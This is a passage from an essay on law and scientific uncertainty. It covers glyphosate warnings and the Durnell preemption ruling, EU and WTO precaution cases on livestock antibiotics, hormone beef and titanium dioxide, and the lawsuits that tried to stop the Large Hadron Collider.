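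The campaigners say these results mirror IARC's. One outside professor, quoted in Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), thought they amounted to "sufficient" evidence in animals and "probable evidence in humans". But according to its *Protocol Development*, NIEHS had dropped its plan to grade the evidence this way and would only discuss its strengths, limits and gaps. The epidemiologist who writes as Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the reviews contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link. He is right about the lack of new data, but the reviews still make it harder for the EPA to repeat "not likely" without explaining why other federal scientists read the animal studies so differently. The EPA agreed in September to share research with the health department,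 but Martin (2026) notes in *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* that the EPA keeps the final decision.

### The warning California could not require

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires the state to list chemicals that IARC considers carcinogenic. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of a listed chemical, and the standard warning is that the chemical is "known to the state of California to cause cancer". California therefore listed glyphosate in 2017, and farm groups and Monsanto sued.

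They relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. A state can fairly easily require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the calories in a meal. If the statement is controversial, the state must show that the requirement directly serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden speech more than necessary.

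California tried to save the warning by rewriting it. The last version said that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, that the EPA had found it unlikely to cause cancer, and that a person's risk depended on their exposure. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected even this version, by two votes to one. The majority thought an ordinary shopper would still take the label to mean that glyphosate was dangerous, a view that most regulators reject. It said California could spread that message through its own advertising instead.

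The judges were right about the original wording, because nobody "knew" that glyphosate caused cancer. Their objection to the last version is weaker, since each sentence was true and it told readers that experts disagreed. Their reasoning seems to leave a state no way to make a company mention a risk that a respectable minority of scientists believe in. The best reply is that if every chemical that worried one scientific body needed a label, shoppers would soon ignore all the labels, including those for known dangers such as asbestos.

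### Europe renews its approval

European agencies reviewed glyphosate again before its approval expired. In July 2023 the food safety agency reported no critical concerns, though it listed gaps in the data, including on diet and on another ingredient in a product it examined. The member states then voted twice without reaching the required majority for or against renewal, so the decision passed to the European Commission, which approved glyphosate for another ten years in November 2023. National governments still decide which products to allow and may restrict their use. Environmental groups challenged the renewal in the EU's General Court in 2024.

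The food safety agency had refused to release several of the unpublished industry studies, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests. In an earlier ruling, in 2019, the same court held that the public's interest in information about a chemical released into the environment outweighed those interests. Outside scientists can check a regulator's conclusion much more easily if they can see the tumor counts the regulator used.

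### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri on several grounds, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the judgment 7 to 2.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) depended on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the federal pesticide act, states may not impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides agreed that a jury verdict about a missing warning counts as a state requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA may approve a label only if it contains every necessary warning, and that the manufacturer must use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without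 a cancer warning, so a state-law duty to add one was different from the federal requirement. The Court had interpreted almost the same words this way in a 2008 case about medical devices.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. The act forbids companies to sell a "misbranded" pesticide, including one whose label lacks a necessary warning. Missouri law demands the same thing, so in her view it adds nothing to the federal requirement. The act also says that EPA registration is never a defense to a charge of violating the act, and is only preliminary evidence that a label complies. As an example, Jackson cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. It did not warn that the container could leak onto the user, and the EPA later fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded product.

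Kavanaugh answered that this provision concerns the EPA's own enforcement, not lawsuits under state law. Jackson also pointed out that the EPA had at least six times let manufacturers, including a Bayer subsidiary, add state cancer warnings without prior approval. Kavanaugh replied that even if Monsanto could have added a warning, the EPA had not required one.

In *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Michael Herz calls this a narrow disagreement about one statute. He considers Jackson's reading plausible but not the only possible one. The federal government had supported her position under President Biden and Monsanto's under President Trump.

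None of the justices decided whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kavanaugh noted that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU agreed with the EPA, but his argument depended on the EPA's approval of the label and would hold even if all the regulators were wrong. He mentioned the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision only in a citation, because that decision threw out the EPA's reasoning but did not change the label. An approval therefore blocks a state lawsuit even if it was poorly reasoned.

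### One national label or many juries

One argument for a single answer is that, without one, the jury most worried about glyphosate would in effect write the label for the whole country, even if most juries saw no need for a warning. If each jury had an 11 in 24 chance of finding for the plaintiff, as in the trials so far, a company facing ten trials would have a 99.8% chance of losing at least one. (Lawyers choose which cases to try, so this is only a rough guide.) Each jury also hears about one sick person from experts whom the lawyers chose, while the EPA reviews all the evidence and must consider what farmers would lose. And it seems unfair to make a company pay for using the label that the law required. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) adds that manufacturers can now put money that would otherwise have gone to lawsuits into new pesticides.

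Supporters of jury trials argue that the EPA could be wrong. The agency depends heavily on manufacturers for its data, and the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) reports that Durnell's lawyer told the justices it works with less information than the FDA has about drugs. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which is how the public learned about Monsanto's role in supposedly independent papers. In an earlier pesticide case, the Supreme Court described lawsuits as a "catalyst" that pushes companies to keep up with new evidence of harm.

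Kavanaugh answered worries about delay by saying that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to act and sue if it refuses. These procedures can be very slow. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to stop the use of another pesticide, chlorpyrifos, on food, and the agency acted only after a court ordered it to in 2021. Critics of glyphosate sued and won, but they are still waiting for a new decision.

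The national answer is more convincing for the wording of labels than for compensation. Farmers in Missouri and Iowa have no reason to read different warnings about the same product. But the EPA doesn't compensate anyone, and if it decides next year that glyphosate causes lymphoma, that won't revive Durnell's claim about the label he read. Congress could separate the two questions, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it set up a fund for injured people and limited lawsuits against manufacturers. Representatives Chellie Pingree, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, have instead introduced a bill to reverse *Durnell*, but Herz thinks it won't pass.

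### What survives

States can still ban a pesticide or restrict its use, as Kavanaugh noted. They probably can't require Proposition 65 warnings on its label. A sign on a store shelf might not count as labeling, but in California the 2023 First Amendment ruling would still be an obstacle to requiring one.

People with cancer can still bring claims that don't depend on the label. *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026) lists defective design, negligent testing, fraud and breach of warranty. A plaintiff could argue that Monsanto should have sold a safer product, and point out that Bayer now makes Roundup for home gardeners without glyphosate. The plaintiff would still have to prove that glyphosate caused the cancer. These claims may also be harder to win, since Durnell won only on the claim about the missing warning.

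The law firm Dechert expects *Durnell* to help companies in other industries with similar federal laws, including makers of over-the-counter drugs. It may not help the acetaminophen companies much, because Congress specified that the over-the-counter drug law does not affect product liability suits.

For most people with Roundup claims, a settlement now matters more than any of these theories. In February, Bayer proposed to pay up to $7.25 billion over about two decades, including to people who develop lymphoma in later years. After the Supreme Court ruled, some people who had opted out asked to rejoin, and the judge delayed the final hearing so administrators could process the requests, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation*. He approved the deal on November 20. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that average payments will range from $10,000 to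 $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, how old they were at diagnosis and how ill they became. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and objectors can appeal.

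## Antibiotics and hormones in livestock: precaution in European and trade law

The precautionary principle lets authorities act before the science is settled, when a decision cannot wait for the forty years of studies that regulators had on glyphosate. The EU's treaties have included the principle since 1993 without defining it, so judges have had to work out when an authority may rely on it. They did much of this in disputes about farm animals. In one, EU ministers banned an antibiotic against the advice of the EU's scientific committee. In another, the EU defended a ban on hormone-treated beef partly with a single scientist's estimate of the cancer risk.

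### An antibiotic for faster growth

For more than thirty years, farmers mixed small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed for pigs, poultry and calves. The animals gained weight faster and needed less food. Doctors didn't give virginiamycin to people, but they used a close relative, pristinamycin, mainly in France. Another relative, Synercid, was about to reach the European market. Doctors hoped these drugs would help patients whose infections no longer responded to vancomycin, then the main treatment for some dangerous hospital bacteria.

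The feared harm required several steps. Virginiamycin kills the susceptible bacteria in a pig's gut and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Because pristinamycin and Synercid are so similar to virginiamycin, bacteria that survive it tend to survive them too (cross-resistance). These bacteria then have to reach people, through meat or contact with animals, and either settle in the human gut or pass their resistance genes to bacteria already living there. Finally, resistant bacteria have to infect a patient who needs pristinamycin or Synercid. In 1998 scientists had good evidence of resistance and cross-resistance in animals, but nobody had proved that the resistance spread to people.

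Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed that January. According to *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance's judgment in the lawsuit that followed, Denmark's veterinary laboratory had found a resistance gene called satA in bacteria from farm animals. The same gene had been found in bacteria that infected hospital patients in France. But the laboratory acknowledged there was no serious threat to public health in Denmark, where doctors didn't use these drugs.

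The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee said that the Danish evidence did not justify the ban. In France, where farmers used virginiamycin and doctors used pristinamycin, the human drug had not become less effective. The committee wanted measurements of how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. It was confident that no harm would appear in the meantime and that monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance.

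The committee had also discussed worrying findings, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998) lists. Researchers had found virginiamycin-resistant strains of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, in 22% of food from pigs and 54% of food from poultry. A Dutch farmer and his chickens carried resistant strains with the same genetic fingerprint, but this is only one case, and the fingerprint can't show whether he caught the strain from the chickens or gave it to them. Days after the committee reported, Danish officials presented a new experiment in which satA had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee replied that the experiment did not "bring new information to the subject".

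In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters. *Antibiotic growth promoters set to be banned* (Clarke, 1998) reported that the four were thought to make up about 80% of the antibiotics in EU pig and poultry feed. The ministers called the ban an interim precaution and told the Commission to reexamine it within two years. They left four other growth promoters on the market because doctors did not use drugs of the same types.

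### When an authority may overrule its scientists

Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002. The court said that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", and that it can't insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. But the authority doesn't need conclusive evidence that the danger is real. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about another of the banned antibiotics, the same court required adequate support for the risk in the available scientific data.

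The authority decides how much risk society should accept when the evidence falls in the wide range between conjecture and proof. It may consider how serious the harm would be, whether it would be reversible and whether it might be delayed. In the formula that compares the consequences of the two possible mistakes, scientists estimate the probability of harm as well as they can, and elected politicians choose the threshold for acting.

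Before it acts, the authority must also obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. The assessment should come from experts who meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. Their advice isn't binding, but an authority that rejects it must explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with" the advice. It can ask the same experts for a further opinion or rely on other evidence at least as strong. It can also accept part of their reasoning and reject their conclusion.

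The ministers accepted the committee's findings on cross-resistance and contaminated meat, but not its view that these findings left time to wait. Much of the disagreement was about whether to act before anyone had measured the danger, and a microbiologist has no special authority on that. The judges wrote that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", since committee members don't answer to voters even indirectly, whereas the Commission answers to the European Parliament.

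American judges reach a similar result when they let an agency prefer its own experts to outsiders, as the Supreme Court did in *Marsh*. The European ruling goes a little further, because it let the authority overrule its own advisers.

### Exceptions on the first day

The judges didn't count the committee's brief dismissal of the rat experiment as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and hadn't followed its own procedures. National officials had discussed the experiment too, but they weren't independent scientists and didn't publish their analysis. So the ministers had relied on the experiment, which they called "major fresh evidence", without a proper independent assessment. The judges said that only exceptional circumstances could excuse this. They found such circumstances, because the ministers already knew enough from the earlier advice, the Danish data and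 Pfizer's own comments.

In *Alpharma* the ministers had no committee opinion on the antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The judges excused that too, because the ministers had advice on the other antibiotics and reports from several international bodies.

*Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, a commentary on the two judgments, criticizes the court for applying its own requirements leniently. Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, argue that policymakers show respect for scientific advice but let policy decide the outcome. Forrester had been one of Pfizer's lawyers. Segnana (2002), by contrast, thinks in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court was right to separate scientific advice from political responsibility as it did, because scientists shouldn't decide which risks are acceptable to society.

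Segnana is right about the principle, but the complaint about leniency is also fair. A duty to consult scientists first doesn't restrain authorities much if judges excuse any that seem well informed. In both cases, the judges announced the duty and excused a breach of it on the same day.

### One cancer in a million women

In 1989 the EU banned imports of beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Three of these, including the estrogen estradiol, occur naturally in animals and people, and the other three are synthetic. The US and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to base any food safety measures stricter than international standards on a risk assessment. The EU lost before a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' legal reasoning.

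In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that a risk assessment must reach a single conclusion, in line with mainstream science. It accepted that responsible governments usually follow mainstream opinion but may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". It thought this especially reasonable when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

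The EU lost anyway. Most of the studies it cited either found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly, or dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general rather than of residues in meat. One expert advising the panel, the American government toxicologist George Lucier, did give evidence that helped the EU. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with estrogens as directed.

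The EU then had about 190 million women. If Lucier was right, hormone-treated beef would eventually give about 190 of them breast cancer, compared with about 21 million who would get it from all causes. No study of beef eaters could detect such a small increase. But WTO members may choose their own level of protection, and a government could reasonably decide that 190 cancers were too many to accept for cheaper beef.

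The Appellate Body objected that Lucier hadn't based the figure on his own research into residues in meat from treated cattle, so his estimate couldn't outweigh the studies that had examined those residues. Lucier was well qualified, and his minority view would have been acceptable if he had shown how he reached it. Judge Kozinski made much the same complaint about the families' experts in the Bendectin case.

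The EU also argued that farmers might inject too much of the hormones or inject them in the wrong place. The judges agreed that a government may consider how people actually behave, but the EU had not assessed how likely such misuse was. The EU's other argument was that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The judges declined to settle that, and said that in any case the principle couldn't cancel an explicit duty to assess the risk. WTO rules do allow a temporary ban when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, as long as the government keeps looking for more. The EU had not relied on that rule, because it wanted its ban to be permanent.

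### From "correct" to "respectable"

The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the US and Canada retaliated with tariffs on about $125 million of European goods a year. The EU then paid for 17 new studies. Its scientific committee concluded that estradiol causes cancer and that nobody could identify a safe amount. In 2003 the EU made the estradiol ban permanent, relabeled the bans on the other five hormones as provisional, and argued that the tariffs should end.

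The new panel consulted scientists who disagreed, then decided for itself which of them to believe. It found the EU's assessment of estradiol inadequate. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in its second hormones ruling, *United States* (2008). It held that a panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

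A minority view can pass this test, but it must come from a qualified and respected source, and other scientists in the field must regard it as legitimate science even if they think it is wrong. The panel must also check that the evidence supports the particular conclusion the government drew. Judge Pointer asked his breast implant panel a similar question, and the plurality in the benzene case let an agency rely on a reputable minority.

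The test works best when neutral scientists tell the panel what their field considers respectable. Two of the panel's advisers had helped write the international hormone safety assessments that the EU was disputing. The Appellate Body held that consulting them was unfair to the EU because they were unlikely to be impartial about criticism of their own work.

The Appellate Body never ruled on whether the science behind the estradiol ban was respectable, because it could not make factual findings itself and the panel's findings were no longer usable. In 2009 the EU and the US made a deal. The EU kept its ban and agreed to import more hormone-free beef, and the US withdrew its tariffs in stages.

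### A mistake about dust

European judges don't always side with regulators. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and many other products. In 2019 the Commission classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, and required warnings on them. A French agency had proposed the classification, and the European Chemicals Agency's expert committee had supported it. Paint and pigment companies sued.

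The case depended largely on one experiment with rats. A rat that inhales enormous amounts of almost any fine dust can develop tumors, because its lungs can no longer clear the particles. The committee therefore had to judge how badly overloaded these rats' lungs were, which depended on how much space the dust took up. It calculated that space using the density of solid titanium dioxide, but the particles form clumps with gaps inside. If half of a clump is empty space, the dust takes up twice as much room as the committee calculated. The overload could then have been much worse than the committee thought, which would make the experiment a poorer guide to what happens in people.

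In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls contentious classification of titanium dioxide* reports that the judges found a "manifest error" in the assessment of the study's reliability. They also held that the law covers only substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer. According to European Coatings, they attributed the danger to particles building up in the lungs, not to the chemical itself.

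France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond their role. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, the court's legal adviser, recommended reversing the decision, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the decision that August. In a press release quoted by eco-INSTITUT (2025), it agreed that the lower court had exceeded the limits of its review. But it held that the lower court was right that the committee had failed to consider everything relevant to the rat study, and that this was enough to annul the classification.

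This distinction is hard to apply. A judge has to understand a lot about particles to see that the committee overlooked something relevant, and is then close to deciding the scientific question. The legal scholar Bailleux criticizes the Court of Justice for using conceptual distinctions to avoid a genuine review for manifest error. The court also did not address what counts as an intrinsic property, although European Coatings reported that the court had confirmed the lower court's view.

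The Commission lost the titanium dioxide case even though it had followed its scientific advisers, whereas the ministers had won the virginiamycin case after rejecting the advice of theirs. In both cases the judges checked whether the authority had considered the relevant evidence, and an authority that adopts a committee's report is responsible for the mistakes in it. The annulment doesn't mean that inhaling the powder is safe, and a new classification is still possible if the committee does the calculation properly. The EU's separate 2022 ban on titanium dioxide in food remains in force.

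### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) considers a strong version, which requires regulation of a possible danger even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein argues that this version "leads in no direction at all" because both regulating and doing nothing carry risks, and the principle therefore forbids both. A health agency that delays a new drug to check for side effects protects some patients, but others may die waiting for it.

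The objection applies to virginiamycin. Without growth promoters, more piglets may get sick, and farmers may then treat them with larger doses of other antibiotics, including some that doctors need. A precaution against resistance could therefore increase it. In the formula, C, the loss from acting wrongly, can include illness as well as money. Someone has to estimate the harm from both acting and not acting before applying the formula.

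Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A vivid danger from a new technology gets attention, while the harm from going without the technology is harder to picture. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an earlier version of his argument, distinguishes the strong principle from a weak one limited to serious or irreversible damage. He doesn't claim that the weak version is paralyzing.

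European courts require scientific support for a risk and a proportionate measure against it, so they don't apply the strong version of the precautionary principle. A proportionate measure suits its purpose, is the least burdensome of the suitable options, and has disadvantages that aren't out of proportion to its goal. An authority that follows these rules has to compare the risks of acting with those of waiting, so it can usually decide whether to act.

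The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defends the principle by attributing the opposition to companies with money at stake and to scientists who demand very strong evidence of harm. That may describe some critics, but it doesn't answer Sunstein, who would object to a regulator who had excellent evidence of one risk and ignored another.

Proportionality is a good answer in principle, but judges enforce it loosely. In farm policy they intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate", so they may uphold a measure even if the regulator's comparison was careless. In their published reasons for banning the four antibiotics, the ministers wrote at length about the drugs doctors might lose but didn't mention that more animals might fall ill.

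### What happened after the ban

Some of the effects Sunstein's argument would predict occurred in Denmark, where farmers had stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters by the end of 1999. More young pigs then got diarrhea after weaning, and antibiotic use for treating sick animals rose from about 48 tonnes in 1996 to 94 tonnes in 2001. But total antibiotic use fell by more than half from its 1994 peak of about 206 tonnes, because growth promoters had accounted for so much of it. A World Health Organization panel that reviewed the Danish experience in 2002 estimated that stopping growth promoters added about 1% to the cost of producing a pig.

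Resistance in animals fell too. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) tested *E. faecium* from Danish chickens. The share resistant to virginiamycin rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997, then fell after the Danish ban to 34% by 2000. The judges in *Pfizer* had described antibiotic resistance as "virtually irreversible", which was one reason for acting early. In chickens, at least, much of it reversed within three years. This weakens the argument that waiting would have been disastrous, but it also shows that the ban reduced resistance on farms, as the ministers wanted.

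The benefit to patients is much harder to find. American farmers kept using virginiamycin to promote growth, which makes the US a useful comparison. Clifford McDonald and colleagues (2001) found bacteria resistant to Synercid on 58% of the chickens they bought in American supermarkets, but in only about 1% of stool samples from people. *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium* (Claycamp and Hooberman 2004), a draft for the FDA, estimated that under its main assumptions, a hospital patient's chance of impaired treatment because of virginiamycin in livestock was at most about one in a million a year. The FDA (2005) said it would revisit the assessment if doctors began using this family of drugs differently.

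Doctors never came to rely much on Synercid. Linezolid, a different type of drug that also works against vancomycin-resistant bacteria, reached the American market in 2000, and doctors generally preferred it. Pfizer had argued in court that new antibiotics would be available if resistance became a problem. The judges answered that doctors need several drugs to choose from, which was reasonable when nobody could count on linezolid continuing to work.

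The scientific committee was probably right that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger, and nobody has shown that banning it saved a patient's life. The ministers' decision to ban it was still defensible, because the ban turned out to cost little and they could have reversed it. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. American companies stopped selling medically important antibiotics to promote growth in livestock in 2017, at the FDA's request.

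## The Large Hadron Collider: claims of a world-ending accident

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash protons together at almost the speed of light. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva, switched it on in September 2008. A few people went to court to stop it because they thought it might destroy the Earth. The EU's ministers could have lifted the virginiamycin ban if it had turned out badly, but the accident these critics feared would have left nobody alive to correct the mistake. Their lawsuits are the closest judges have come to ruling on a harm that would be unprecedented, irreversible and global, although no court decided whether the fears had any scientific basis.

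### Black holes and strangelets

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Any amount of matter will form one if it is squeezed tightly enough. According to Einstein's theory, the gravity between two colliding protons is much too weak to do this. In 1999, physicists reviewing an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), wrote that an accelerator able to make a dangerous black hole was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second.

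Such a black hole would be far smaller than an atom. Most physicists expect it to vanish almost instantly by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974, but nobody has observed this happening. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, and a colleague wrote that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". A black hole that survived and stayed inside the Earth could swallow one particle after another and eventually consume the planet.

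The other feared object was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. If strangelets exist, are more stable than ordinary nuclei and carry a negative charge, one could attract nearby nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until nothing else was left. The worry was mainly about collisions between heavy nuclei, and the LHC also collides lead nuclei.

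### What cosmic rays had already tested

CERN asked five physicists to review these dangers. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that sometimes strike the atmosphere with more energy than an LHC collision. About 250,000 of these high-energy particles hit the Earth every second. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is roughly

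250,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ = 3.5 × 10²² collisions.

CERN planned about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC program on Earth more than 100,000 times without destroying the planet.

But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. Two protons in the LHC collide head-on, so a black hole they made could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

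The reviewers expected any black hole the collider made to decay at once. If it didn't, it would probably have an electric charge, and ordinary matter slows down charged objects. Billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. The remaining worry was a black hole that was both stable and neutral, which no consistent theory predicts.

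For that case they used a paper by Steven Giddings, one of the theorists who had first suggested that the LHC could make black holes, and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, a black hole would need billions of years to do any harm. With only five, it might need as little as 300,000 years, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's critical study of the dispute. But black holes that grew this quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Astronomers can see many of these stars that are far too old to have survived if cosmic rays made such black holes.

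Neutron stars were less useful than white dwarfs because the strong magnetic fields of neutron stars reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They cited a single 2007 paper for five of them.

The case against strangelets was simpler. The forces holding one together would be about as strong as those in an ordinary nucleus, while collisions at RHIC reach about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet there to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by four physicists from MIT and Yale, also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

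### Who disagreed

Johnson found no particle physicist anywhere who publicly argued that the LHC might be unsafe, though nearly 9,000 physicists took part in CERN's experiments. In the Bendectin litigation, by contrast, the families had found several qualified experts in relevant fields.

The best-known critic was Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen, who trained in immunology and became a pioneer of chaos theory. He had published more than 300 papers, but he described the LHC's critics as "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". He calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC has been running at close to full energy since 2015. Two major journals rejected his paper, and a director at a Max Planck institute for gravitational physics called his argument invalid.

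Rainer Plaga had better credentials. He was an astrophysicist who had worked at another Max Planck institute and was now a German civil servant. He also made a more modest claim, that Giddings and Mangano had not ruled out every danger. In one model, he wrote, a black hole could grow quickly and release as much energy as 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also thought that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs, and suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy gradually.

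Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga's first argument within 19 days but never addressed the second. The two physicists who had devised the model Plaga used then argued in a paper with a colleague that the LHC was not dangerous. Unruh said the critics had missed his point, because physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

An outsider had little reason to side with the critics. The near-unanimity of particle physicists is harder to judge as evidence, because most of them wanted the experiment to go ahead. Four of the five reviewers listed CERN as their employer, and the first version of their report listed the fifth there too. CERN had also approved a visiting position for Giddings before he began the safety paper. By Goldman's reasoning about independent experts, agreement among 9,000 colleagues who hoped to use the same machine is much weaker evidence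 than agreement among 9,000 experts with no connection to one another. But the physicists had published their arguments, and astrophysicists with no connection to CERN could check the ones about white dwarfs.

### Wagner's lawsuit and the problem of standing

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had also raised the alarm about RHIC, and Luis Sancho, who called himself a researcher in "Time Theory", filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against the US Department of Energy and others. They had no lawyer. According to Ashley Tan, an editor at a Michigan law journal, they accused the government of failing to study the LHC's environmental effects and of ignoring the EU's precautionary principle. The government questioned whether Sancho had standing, which requires an injury to the person suing. It argued that he had alleged no personal injury, since the LHC could affect him only by destroying the whole world.

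Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the US was not involved enough in the LHC for the environmental law to apply. She acknowledged a "disagreement among scientists" that concerned not only physicists, but thought politicians should deal with it.

Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). To have standing, he had to show that he had suffered an injury or was credibly threatened with one, that the US government caused it, and that a ruling in his favor would probably prevent it. The judges said he had shown none of these. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact". The US was only an observer on CERN's council and had no control over the collider. CERN was not a party to the case, so an order against the US government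 would not have stopped the collider.

The judges did not say how likely the end of the world would have to be for a fear of it to be more than speculative. Their order isn't binding precedent, and courts have sometimes let people sue over quite small risks. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about one in 200,000, and the group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or three of them would probably get cancer because of the rule.

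This way of counting doesn't work for a global catastrophe. Suppose the LHC had a one-in-200,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The expected number of deaths among 500,000 members would again be 2.5, but almost certainly none of them would die, and if any did, all of them would. A judge who asks whether some member will probably be hurt would hear the cancer case and dismiss the LHC case, although the expected harm to the members is at least as great.

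In 2013 the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", while acknowledging that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". Neither phrase makes clear whether a graver harm can make up for a lower probability, as Judge Wright allowed when he interpreted "endanger" in the leaded gasoline case. The government's argument that everyone shared Sancho's fear is weaker, because the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change in 2007 even though the whole world shares that risk.

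Wagner's case would have failed even with better evidence of danger, because he was suing a government that didn't control the LHC. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email, without giving reasons. MIT Technology Review's *the case of the collider and the great black hole* (2010) attributed the failures to jurisdiction, not the science. CERN's treaties require it to offer arbitration or a similar process for private claims, but CERN could design the process itself, and Johnson knew of nobody who had tried it. In practice, CERN and its member governments decided for themselves whether the collider was safe.

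### What the German court required

One critic sued to make the German government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect life, which gave her a firmer legal basis than Wagner had. Lower courts turned her down, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint.

Unlike the American judges, the German judges described what a complainant would have to show. She had to explain coherently how the experiment could cause the damage, and a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. She also had to address the arguments against her theory at a reasonable technical level, and she could not rely on assumptions that contradicted the field's established knowledge. However great the feared harm, she had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the end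 of the world. Otherwise, the judges said, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

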